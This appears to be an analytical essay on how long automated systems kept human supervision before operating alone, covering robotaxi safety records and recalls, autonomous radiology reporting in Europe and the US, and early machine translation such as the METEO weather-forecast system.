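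The count may leave out help that a car receives while it keeps moving. In mid-2026 Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week across the country. At the California rate, its cars would make about 117 stops an hour. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty in February, so each would handle fewer than two stops an hour. Either the agents have a lot of spare time or they also answer many requests that don't involve a stop.

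Waymo's cars needed help at the same rate per mile in the second and third quarters. They can usually stop and wait for that help, so the company could remove its drivers long before its cars could handle every situation alone. Needing help every 200 miles would be alarming if the help were needed to prevent a crash.

A slow connection is more dangerous at Tesla, whose remote staff can drive the cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that network delays varied among the seven companies, which seem to set their own limits on how much delay is safe. Only Waymo had remote staff overseas, some of them in the Philippines.

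### How Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers'

The newest comparison, from Waymo itself, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
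| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row means that Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. For the last row, Waymo also raised the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police.

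The distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure is for deaths alone, whereas Waymo's comparison combines deaths and serious injuries.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers read the crash reports that self-driving companies had sent to the federal government and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads. They then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes with the automation engaged, 22% met that standard, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo.

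Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's overall rate was 81% lower, which is close to the company's own figure.

Both studies have weaknesses that probably favour Waymo. Its cars often drive empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The comparison is biased against Waymo in other ways, because human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies have strong reasons to report theirs. None of these biases seems large enough to account for a difference of around 80%.

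Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes has barely changed as its mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The latest figure is 82%, across 38 times the distance. Waymo moved into new areas and changed its benchmark between the two comparisons, so its software may have improved more than these figures suggest. Still, its cars were already much safer than human drivers on this measure when it served only a few cities, and the added mileage has made the evidence much stronger.

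### Freeways and recalls

Waymo's crash comparison leaves out human driving on freeways, where the company has had to withdraw its driverless service twice. It began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026. In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars because its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Such a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may go.

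Freeway rides returned at the end of July, but the cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active work zone near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every other market too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel, so the human backup has returned there. The department has not set a date for lifting the ban and first wants proof that the cars can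 reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the closed lanes, and its only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways. A second recall that day covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed with a software update.

The closed-lane incidents behind the November recall caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in any crash rate. They worried the regulator because the same mistake kept happening after Waymo had tried to correct it. In December 2025 Waymo also recalled cars that had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says federal regulators began examining in November 2026 whether the recall's fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents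 happened after Waymo had installed it.

A low average crash rate may therefore be necessary to keep the human out of the car, but it isn't sufficient, because a regulator can bring the human back over one recognisable type of mistake that the company can't stop its cars from making.

### Tesla's robotaxis

In October 2020, Tesla began letting selected owners use software that drives on city streets while they supervise. It opened its own robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a safety monitor in the front seat.

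Tesla's robotaxi service kept a human backup for somewhere between 7 and 14 months. Elon Musk announced the removal of the safety monitors in January 2026, but *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that Tesla first moved them into chase cars. They were still watching from there, so supervision ended after January, probably by August.

That is much shorter than Waymo's 3.5 years in Phoenix, but Tesla's customers had already been supervising its software for more than four years. Measured from October 2020, the gap for Tesla's software in Austin is 5.25 to almost 6 years.

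Tesla has also published far less evidence. On 22 July 2026 its AI chief said the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The company announced a total of one million on 3 September. Even if nobody had been hurt in those million miles, the rule of three would show only that the injury rate was below 3 per million miles, a limit about four times the human rate RAND used.

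Dow notes that government documents had listed at least 17 robotaxi incidents by May. The article doesn't specify how many happened with a monitor on board, so dividing the 17 by the unsupervised miles wouldn't give a valid crash rate.

The newest total, which Tesla claimed in December 2026, is larger, at 10 million "autonomous" miles. It is less informative because, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, it was unclear whether it included supervised rides or testing. The fleet had grown to more than 1,300 vehicles, some of them two-seat Cybercabs with no steering wheel or pedals.

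### What the federal crash data leave out

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. It does not require them to report how many miles they drive, or whether a human was supervising at the time of a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Its researchers identified 50 crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars that a person would probably have reported to the police, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company.

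Raw counts are misleading too. Until the rules changed in 2025, a company had to report a car that scraped its underside while entering a car park. Driverless cars also carry expensive sensors, so a light knock can cause enough property damage to exceed the reporting threshold. IIHS reads every report by hand, which it considers unsustainable as fleets grow.

Another problem with the data for customers' cars is deciding whether the software or the driver was in control. Senator Markey's office questioned Tesla's practice of attributing a crash to its software only if the software was active in the last five seconds before impact. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds, so a crash that happens ten seconds after the driver takes control is included in the federal count but not in Tesla's statistics. Markey also asked whether Tesla's automatic data collection misses crashes that damage the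 car's communication equipment.

### Whether owners can stop watching

Tesla owners have had to supervise their cars' automated driving for more than six years, and in December 2026 the product was still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". A few cars from other makers have Level 3 features, which let the driver stop watching the road in limited conditions, but IIHS calls such vehicles very rare.

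Robotaxis probably became driverless before privately owned cars because a taxi company controls more of the task. It chooses the streets, maintains the sensors and can take every car off the freeway at short notice. It also has staff ready to help a car that gets stuck. A private owner may want to travel anywhere in the country, even with a dirty camera, and if the car can't continue, the only person available to help may be a sleeping passenger.

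### Cruise, trucks and Chinese robotaxis

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, is the clearest case of a complete reversal. Its employees began riding around San Francisco in its cars with safety drivers in 2017, and members of the public began riding without safety drivers in February 2022. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

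California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted driverless service everywhere. It resumed some supervised driving in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work that December. Waymo's service in San Francisco continued throughout, so the suspension was due to Cruise's conduct and technology rather than regulators turning against driverless cars in general.

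Trucking has also had a reversal. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with safety drivers in 2021 and ran its first commercial loads without them in late April 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR. Aurora said the truck didn't need this observer, but an observer in the driver's seat is hard to distinguish from a human backup.

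In China, Baidu opened a supervised robotaxi service to the public in Changsha in April 2020. It received permits for paid driverless rides a little over two years later, in August 2022, but for parts of two other cities, Wuhan and Chongqing. Baidu's remote staff could take over the driving.

| Service | First supervised use in real work | First unsupervised public service | Gap | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
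| Waymo, Phoenix streets | April 2017 | October 2020 | 3.5 years | None on city streets |
| Cruise, San Francisco | 2017 | February 2022 | About 4.5 years | October 2023 |
| Baidu, several cities | April 2020 | August 2022 | 2.3 years | None recorded here |
| Aurora, Dallas to Houston | 2021 | April 2025 | About 3.5 years | May 2025 |
| Tesla robotaxis, Austin | June 2025 | January to August 2026 | 7 to 14 months | None recorded here |
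| Tesla customers' cars | October 2020 | Open | More than 6 years | Not applicable |

The closed gaps range from about half a year to 4.5 years, much shorter than the quarter-century for office lifts. But each of these companies had spent years on development before its first useful trip, or could learn from others that had. The table also omits companies that gave up before removing a driver, which makes the typical gap look shorter than it was.

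### What the companies forecast

Company leaders expected all this to happen much sooner.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012: Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo's driverless service opened to the public after eight |
| 2016: Ford planned a robotaxi service by 2021, with cars that had no steering wheel | Argo AI, the company developing Ford's software, closed in 2022 |
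| 2017: General Motors planned a driverless service in large cities in 2019 | Cruise admitted the public in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |
| 2018: Waymo planned to add up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo had 4,488 cars of all kinds in November 2026 |
| 2019: Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had about 1,300 in December 2026 |

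These forecasts are well-known failures, so they make forecasters look worse than a complete list would. But each was made when the software could already drive well with a person watching and still lacked most of the nines of reliability it needed to drive without one. Companies also had reasons to sound confident, because forecasts attract investors and engineers.

Outside observers made similar mistakes. In 2017 Robohub predicted that companies would rush to claim other cities once the Phoenix pilot had succeeded. Later cities were quicker, as it expected, but the rush took most of a decade to come. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by November 2026.

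Forecasts of growth have missed by less. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that Waymo's weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that they could reach a million by early 2026. In February 2026 they were above 400,000. That forecast was too high by a factor of about 2.5, whereas Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis is still too high by a factor of nearly 800. Waymo's service already ran without drivers, so forecasting its growth didn't require predicting when they could be removed.

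## Radiology: autonomous reports for the clearest scans

European hospitals can now buy software that reports some normal chest X-rays and mammograms with no radiologist involved. It is unclear how many use it that way. A Dutch hospital that tested one such product on about 20,000 X-rays still has a doctor check every result.

Human review of the system's output is easy to keep in radiology because a report can wait for a signature. At the Dutch hospital, reading a chest X-ray takes only three or four minutes.

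### From marking spots to reporting whole scans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. These systems mark places where a radiologist should look. Early versions marked too many harmless spots, according to Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast-screening software. Newer tools based on deep learning also rate how suspicious each spot is, but a radiologist still reads the whole image.

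In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later radiologists are scarce. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* cites a Royal College of Radiologists estimate that the UK's shortage of consultant radiologists is over 30%. Software has done well on accuracy, the subject of Hinton's forecast, but the forecast was a poor guide to how many radiologists hospitals would need.

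### How ChestLink decides what to report

The Lithuanian company Oxipit announced on 29 March 2022 that its chest X-ray software, ChestLink, had received a CE mark, which allows its sale in the European Union. Oxipit (2022) called it the first approved imaging product to make diagnoses on its own. According to the registered purpose, which the website beudamed copied from the EU's device database, if the software classifies an X-ray with high confidence as showing nothing that needs action, it writes the report and no radiologist reads the film. It sends all other films to a radiologist.

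ChestLink operates autonomously only on selected films, and its threshold for calling a film normal is very high. It refers a film to a person if anything looks even slightly suspicious, so most of the films it refers may also be normal. With a lower threshold, it would clear more normal films but also miss more abnormal ones.

Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* gives several reasons for starting with normal films. Radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities, so there may be no agreed answer for the software to match. The software also works from the image alone, without the patient history that radiologists have. Normal reports are simpler to write, too, because they don't have to explain what is wrong.

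Each hospital is supposed to introduce ChestLink in three stages. The software first runs on old X-rays to show what share it could handle. It then drafts reports on new X-rays, and the hospital's radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff check the drafts. In the third stage, it reports alone.

Before the CE mark, second-stage pilots had run for more than a year and covered over 500,000 images. In Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, the company's chief executive said that the pilots had produced no clinically relevant errors. Only the films that ChestLink called normal count as tests of this claim. If it called 8% of the 500,000 images normal, or 40,000 films, the rule of three would put the error rate below 1 in 13,000. This assumes that the people checking the reports caught every error.

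### The Danish study

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, compared software with radiologists on chest X-rays of 1,529 adults at four hospitals in the Copenhagen area. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* identifies the software as ChestLink. Three specialists in chest imaging labelled every X-ray, and the researchers treated their labels as the correct answers.

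| Specialists' label | Software called it normal | Software sent it to a radiologist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 10 | 1,090 | 1,100 |
| Normal | 120 | 309 | 429 |
| All films | 130 | 1,399 | 1,529 |

ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the abnormal films (its sensitivity). It correctly cleared only 28% of the normal films, or 7.8% of all films.

The sensitivity overstates how safe the autonomous reports were. Of the 130 films that ChestLink would have reported as normal, ten (7.7%) were abnormal. Some of the ten may not have mattered, because the specialists' labels included a category for unremarkable changes, but one was critical. With one critical finding missed in 130 reports, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%.

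The hospitals' original reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal films and 93.5% of the critical ones. This comparison makes the software look better than it is, because the software sent 91% of films to people, and a program that sent every film to people would have a sensitivity of 100%.

It is better to judge autonomous reporting by the harm it could add. The original reports missed 39 critical cases, and letting ChestLink report its 130 films alone would have added at most one more. These numbers make a fairly strong case for letting it work alone, but so few films qualify that a hospital would gain little.

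### The NHS silent trial

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test of a different product, Annalise CXR, which ran silently for 12 months at five National Health Service hospital sites in the UK. It analysed 63,083 X-rays and classified 12,422 of them, or 20%, as normal. The researchers used a language-processing tool to classify the radiologists' written reports, then compared the results with Annalise CXR's classifications.

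The software classified 18.5% of all films as normal in agreement with the reports. It also classified about 750 films as normal that apparently were not reported as normal. Experts reviewed the disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly lesions that were subtle or overlapped other structures.

The review also excluded 412 cases in which the language-processing tool had misread the report. If these all came from the group of 750, more than half of the software's apparent misses were the tool's misreadings. As real misses become rarer, such errors make up a larger share of the apparent misses, and people have to identify them by hand.

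Storey and colleagues put the rate of significant misses at 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 films. Among the 12,422 films that no radiologist would read, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400, which is five times the published rate. The true rate could be higher, because a finding that both the software and the radiologist missed would not show up as a disagreement.

The paper's proposal is also more modest than autonomous reporting, because a radiologist would still read the films that look normal, though hospitals could give them a lower priority.

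### Why coverage is low

Coverage depends on how many films are normal and how many of those the software dares to clear:

coverage = share of films that are normal × share of normal films cleared

| Setting | Films that are normal | Normal films cleared | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen hospitals (ChestLink) | 28% | 28% | 7.8% |
| Five NHS sites (Annalise) | 53% | 35% | 18.5% |
| Leiden hospital (ChestLink) | About 50% | 30–40% | 15–20% |
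| Primary care (Oxipit's highest figures) | 80% | 40% | 32% |

The first three rows come from tests in which the software's output did not replace a radiologist's. The last row combines Oxipit's claims that up to 80% of X-rays in primary care are normal and that ChestLink can handle up to 40% of normal X-rays. The 40% figure is from Oxipit's *UKIO 2024 highlights*. Oxipit has also advertised that ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, but with a limit of 40% of normal X-rays, it could reach 40% of all reports only if every X-ray were normal.

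Autonomous reporting would save little time in Leiden, between about 35 and 80 minutes of reading a day. The hospital takes 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day, of which 15% to 20% would be reported autonomously, and each takes three to four minutes to read.

### Permission and practice

Leiden University Medical Centre began working with Oxipit in 2018. It first tried automatic reports for every kind of chest X-ray, but found this premature because the software lacked clinical context. It then switched to separating normal X-rays from abnormal ones. In the centre's tests, Oxipit's ChestLink software had a sensitivity of 99.9%.

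The hospital still hasn't moved to autonomous reporting. In its account of the project, Oxipit attributes this to Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act, under which a physician must validate a diagnosis before it reaches the patient or the referring doctor. The AI Act looks like a weak reason for now, because its human oversight duty for medical devices does not apply until August 2028, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Dutch law may be enough on its own to prevent autonomous reporting, because a CE mark allows a company to sell a product but does not determine who must sign a diagnosis.

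Oxipit expected the first autonomous reports in early 2023. It is unclear whether any hospital met that date, and neither Oxipit nor its new owner appears to have published a count. Sectra (2026), a Swedish medical IT company, announced in March that it was buying Oxipit and expected no material effect on its own sales or operating profit that year. This suggests that Oxipit's business was still small four years after the CE mark.

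### Breast screening

European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% are normal. On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced a CE certificate for software that can report clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist. At least one radiologist must read all remaining examinations. The certificate covers organised screening of the general population, but not patients with symptoms. The software's risk class, IIb, means medium to high risk, according to MedTech Dive.

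Overall accuracy would be a useless test for such a system. Screening finds cancer in about 6 women per 1,000, so a program that labeled every mammogram normal would be correct about 99.4% of the time.

PRAIM, the main study behind the certificate, compared radiologists reading mammograms with and without the software's support. Vara funded the study, which covered 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. Because people read every mammogram, the study can't show how many cancers Vara's software would miss on its own.

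Vara's monitoring system tracks each site's equipment and results, and returns the site to full human reading if they move outside set limits. Nobody watches individual cases, so the arrangement still counts as unsupervised. This monitoring could quickly catch a new scanner whose images the software misreads, but would be slow to reveal a modest rise in missed cancers. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month and normally finds 12 cancers. If the software starts missing two of them, the monthly count falls to 10, but chance alone often moves it by three or four, so the drop would take about a year to stand out clearly.

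No screening programme has to adopt autonomous reporting, and Vara doesn't expect any to do so "tomorrow". Adoption depends on national guidelines, which can be demanding. The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence generation when your digital technology is relevant to a national screening* tells developers that screening tests need evidence that "meets a higher bar".

Programmes can also save much of the reading work without autonomous reports. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram, then one radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest. This cut the number of readings by 44% and found more cancers. Coverage was zero, since a human still read every mammogram. According to Femtech Insider, Vara has had permission since October 2025 for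 a similar role as an independent second reader.

Double reading 1,000 mammograms takes 2,000 human readings. Replacing the second reader with software saves 1,000 of them. Then letting the software report half of the mammograms alone would save only another 500 and add most of the new risk, so a programme has little reason to hurry into this second step.

### The position in the United States

American hospitals use a lot of radiology software. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counts 1,094 radiology products among the 1,430 AI devices that the FDA cleared from 1995 to 2025. None of them seems to be allowed to issue a final report without a physician. The main product types mark findings, rate how suspicious they are, or move urgent scans up the queue.

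Newer technology hasn't changed this yet. In September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large model trained on a wide range of data. According to *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026), the software helps detect and locate abnormalities.

Two companies also received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation in 2026 for software that drafts reports. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers Aidoc's First Read, which writes preliminary text for chest X-rays. Harrison.ai's designation followed in November, and the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes its software as investigational, with a radiologist approving every report. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA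 during development but does not allow it to sell the product, and only 16% of devices with the designation have reached the market.

Even these products would therefore keep the human backup, but they could save a lot of time. In Harrison.ai's own pilot study, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports in about half the usual time. In 2024 Northwestern Medicine used its own reporting tool in 11 hospitals, and Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* (2025) claims productivity gains of up to 40% over nearly 24,000 reports.

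The FDA has resisted looser rules even for supervised software. Harrison.ai asked it to exempt several types of radiology software from review before sale, arguing partly that radiologists would readily notice if the software got worse. The FDA refused in April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that a patient's true condition may not be known until after a wrong result has done harm. Without a biopsy, for example, a doctor often can't tell whether a suspicious spot on a mammogram is cancer. If radiologists can't reliably spot the software's errors while reading the same images, an unsupervised system's errors would be even harder to catch.

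Two American radiologists' organisations also objected early. Their letter, quoted in AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, argued that sufficiently safe autonomous AI was "a long way off" and called for more rigorous testing and for monitoring after release. Their members are paid to read scans and so have a financial interest in the outcome, but the organisations were right that the evidence is thin. A team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that only three of more than 1,300 AI devices authorised in the US had been tested for whether they improve patients' health, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

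### Why eye screening came first

The FDA does allow autonomous diagnosis outside radiology. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes) without a clinician interpreting the result.

IDx-DR was probably easier to authorise because it looks for one disease, whereas a chest X-ray can show dozens of problems. Its output is also simple, either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the test in a year, so a patient with a missed early case gets another chance. And it works in primary care clinics, where no eye specialist was reading the photographs. Many patients would otherwise have had no examination, so the software could be useful without outperforming a specialist. In its main trial, it detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease, far below ChestLink's sensitivity.

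Adoption was slow after authorisation. By June 2023, more than five years later, a database of 11 billion US insurance claims held only about 15,000 for AI diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, in a country with tens of millions of diabetics. Scotland's screening programme has used simpler, rule-based grading software since 2011, but in the mid-2020s the programmes in the rest of the UK still relied entirely on human graders.

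| Task | First supervised use in real work | First unsupervised public service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays in Europe (ChestLink) | By March 2021 | Planned for early 2023, unconfirmed | Unknown; about 2 years if the plan held |
| Breast screening in Germany (Vara) | 2019 | Open | About 7 years or more |
| Report drafting at Northwestern | By 2024 | Open | More than 2 years |
| Diabetic eye screening in the US (IDx-DR) | None recorded here | 2018 | About zero |

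The table leaves out the mammography tools of 1998 because they only marked spots for a radiologist and never did the whole task. Counting from them would give a gap of 28 years.

### Who answers for a missed finding

A hospital that stops checking normal films saves a few minutes on each but bears the cost of the misses. The inspection formula from factory work shows how easily that cost can exceed the savings. Suppose a radiologist costs $10 per film and would catch 90% of the software's misses. At the NHS trial's rate of one significant miss in 400 cleared films, having a radiologist read them saves money if the average miss costs more than about $4,400. A late cancer diagnosis can easily cost far more. If the average were $100,000, the software's miss rate would have to be about 22 times lower before the hospital could save money by ending the checks.

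It is also unclear who would pay. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that courts have set few precedents for AI in radiology. When a radiologist signs the report, patients have an obvious person to sue. Johns Hopkins researchers found that people consistently hold the physician more liable than the software company, the hospital or the regulator. Without a radiologist, the claim would fall on the hospital, the software company or both, and each has reason to want the other to insure it. Leiden is still working out insurance cover as part of its preparations.

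The law may also discourage doctors from overruling the software. Researchers led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University showed mock jurors two invented malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a problem that the software had flagged. The patient won the support of 72.9% of jurors when the problem was a brain bleed and 78.7% when it was lung cancer. Both shares were lower when the software had also missed the problem, and when jurors learned how often the software was wrong.

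These experiments concern supervised software, so they don't show how a jury would treat an autonomous report. But they suggest that some radiologists will order extra scans to protect themselves, which would reduce the savings from supervised use. That could give hospitals more reason to remove the radiologist from the simplest cases, if someone else accepted the liability.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to be required to carry enough insurance. Mandatory insurance would put a price on the risk of autonomous reports, which might help hospitals decide whether to use them.

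### Who pays for the software

US payment rules give hospitals little reason to remove the radiologist. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays a fee for a physician's interpretation of a scan, and a report produced without a physician does not clearly qualify. US insurers have had a specific billing code for AI-read retinal photographs since 2021, but AI eye screening has spread slowly, which suggests that being able to bill for autonomous reads is not enough to get them widely adopted.

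The American College of Radiology (2026) complained to the US health department that the federal government has no consistent policy on paying for AI. Medicare usually treats the software as overhead or includes it in the existing fee for the scan. Many vendors charge per patient, so a hospital can pay more for each scan without earning more. The College also argued that AI often adds to radiologists' work at first, because they have to check its output. This conflicts with the time savings that Harrison.ai and Northwestern reported, though both were assessing their own software.

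The College wants AI's main users to be people who could do the same job without it. That would make sense for a tool that assists a radiologist, but if it applied to every AI tool, it would rule out autonomous reporting, however accurate the software became.

### Radiologists debate autonomy

RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* describes a debate between two Philadelphia radiologists at the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting over whether AI can interpret chest X-rays alone. Warren Gefter argued that current AI is not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. Saurabh Jha replied that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis, so reporting them doesn't require a medical degree and AI can do it. In an informal poll by the society's bulletin, 68.4% sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha.

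Jha's argument is about how much harm an error does. A missed shadow on an X-ray does little harm if a CT scan will follow anyway, but far more if the doctor takes a normal report as a reason to stop looking.

Amy Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford whom the society asked to comment, mostly sided with Gefter. She estimated that 15% to 20% of AI-written reports contain unsupported statements, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that never took place. When she compared four models, radiologists accepted 28% to 67% of the reports, and 5% to 55% contained invented content, depending on the model.

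Her figures are a strong argument against letting such models write full reports alone. They are much less relevant to ChestLink, which only classifies films as clearly normal or not. Hong also wants "zero hallucination" before autonomy, a stricter standard than anyone applies to radiologists, who missed 39 critical cases in the Danish study. She expects developers to solve hallucination very soon, but a more accurate model still couldn't take legal responsibility for its reports.

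## Machine translation: unedited output and post-editing side by side

A hospital needs someone to answer for a radiology report, but anyone can paste a foreign web page into a free translator and use the output unchecked. People have done this since 1997, when the output was often hard to read. Translators still check and correct machine translations of many other texts, such as contracts and consent forms, which is called post-editing. There is therefore no single figure for how long machine translation kept a human backup, since some uses never had one and others still do.

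### From a staged demonstration to free web translation

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The organisers had picked sentences that suited a program with 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said machines might be translating in several important fields within three to five years.

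Twelve years later, a US government committee called ALPAC compared machine and human translations of scientific Russian. Way's *Quality expectations of machine translation* reports that 36 English speakers, half of whom read scientific Russian well, rated three translations of each kind for clarity and for how much of the original information they kept. ALPAC reported in 1966 that it saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and the US government cut most of its funding for the field. Even so, scientists at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, were already using unedited machine translations to get the gist of Russian papers.

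Free web translation began in December 1997, when the search engine AltaVista launched Babel Fish. Google was translating roughly 75 billion words a day by 2012 and 143 billion by May 2016. It began switching to neural networks only later that year, which brought a large improvement. Way cites one comparison, on English talks translated into German, in which a neural system made about half as many word-order mistakes as its closest older rival and its output needed about a quarter fewer edits.

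Google's volume had nearly doubled before that improvement. Way argues that people would stop using machine translation if it weren't good enough for their purposes, which is convincing for a free service that anyone can abandon.

### How METEO translated forecasts alone

METEO, a system from the University of Montreal, began translating Canadian weather forecasts from English into French in May 1977. *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* (Kittredge, 1981) called it the first system in the world to produce large quantities of translation that normally needed no revision.

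*The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) reports that the weather translation office had about 18,000 words to translate a day. About 7,000 of them were in bulletins that METEO was not built for, such as ice warnings, and translators handled these. METEO took the other 11,000 and translated about 80% of them with no human involved, or about 49% of the office's total. Kittredge reports a larger daily load, about 30,000 words, but a similar success rate.

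Translators could let METEO run unsupervised because it translated a sentence only if it recognised every word and the whole grammatical structure. Otherwise it sent the English sentence, untranslated, to a translator's screen. Most of the rejected sentences had mistakes in spelling, punctuation or layout. In this early form of selective autonomy, translators only spot-checked the sentences that METEO had accepted.

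Such a strict test would reject most ordinary English. Weather forecasts passed it because they form a sublanguage, a specialised variety with a small vocabulary and its own grammar. They are written like telegrams, with hardly any full verbs, and almost every sentence is one of five types. The most important type names a condition, such as rain or fog, and may add how it will change, where and when.

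The translators' jobs seem to have improved. The forecasts were so repetitive that few translators had previously stayed longer than six months. By the early 1980s all but one had been there for at least two or three years. Automation had taken over the easy parts of the job, which Bainbridge warned can make the rest harder, but those parts were also what had driven people away.

The 80% measures coverage, not accuracy, and Thouin gives no error rate for the sentences METEO accepted. He thought it unwise to give up human control over them, and wanted translators to be able to reread and correct them. Translators may have done so later. *"Specialized" Machine Translation* (Chandioux and Grimaila, 1996) describes government translators as responsible for "post-editing" METEO's output, though this may only mean finishing the rejected sentences.

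METEO had human reviewers when it moved to a new domain. For the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, Chandioux and Grimaila's company adapted it to American forecasts in a few months. The new version translated 306,000 words during the Games, and the company rated the results as 93.2% perfect. Bilingual Canadian meteorologists corrected the output, and the two on duty each day did the work of about nine translators.

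### Why aircraft manuals were harder

The Montreal team next tried aircraft maintenance manuals, which have a far larger vocabulary and much more ambiguous grammar. A phrase such as "wing fold logic tree diagram" has many possible structures, and choosing the right one requires knowledge of aircraft. In a test reported by Macklovitch (1984), the system produced no translation for about a third of the sentences, titles and table entries.

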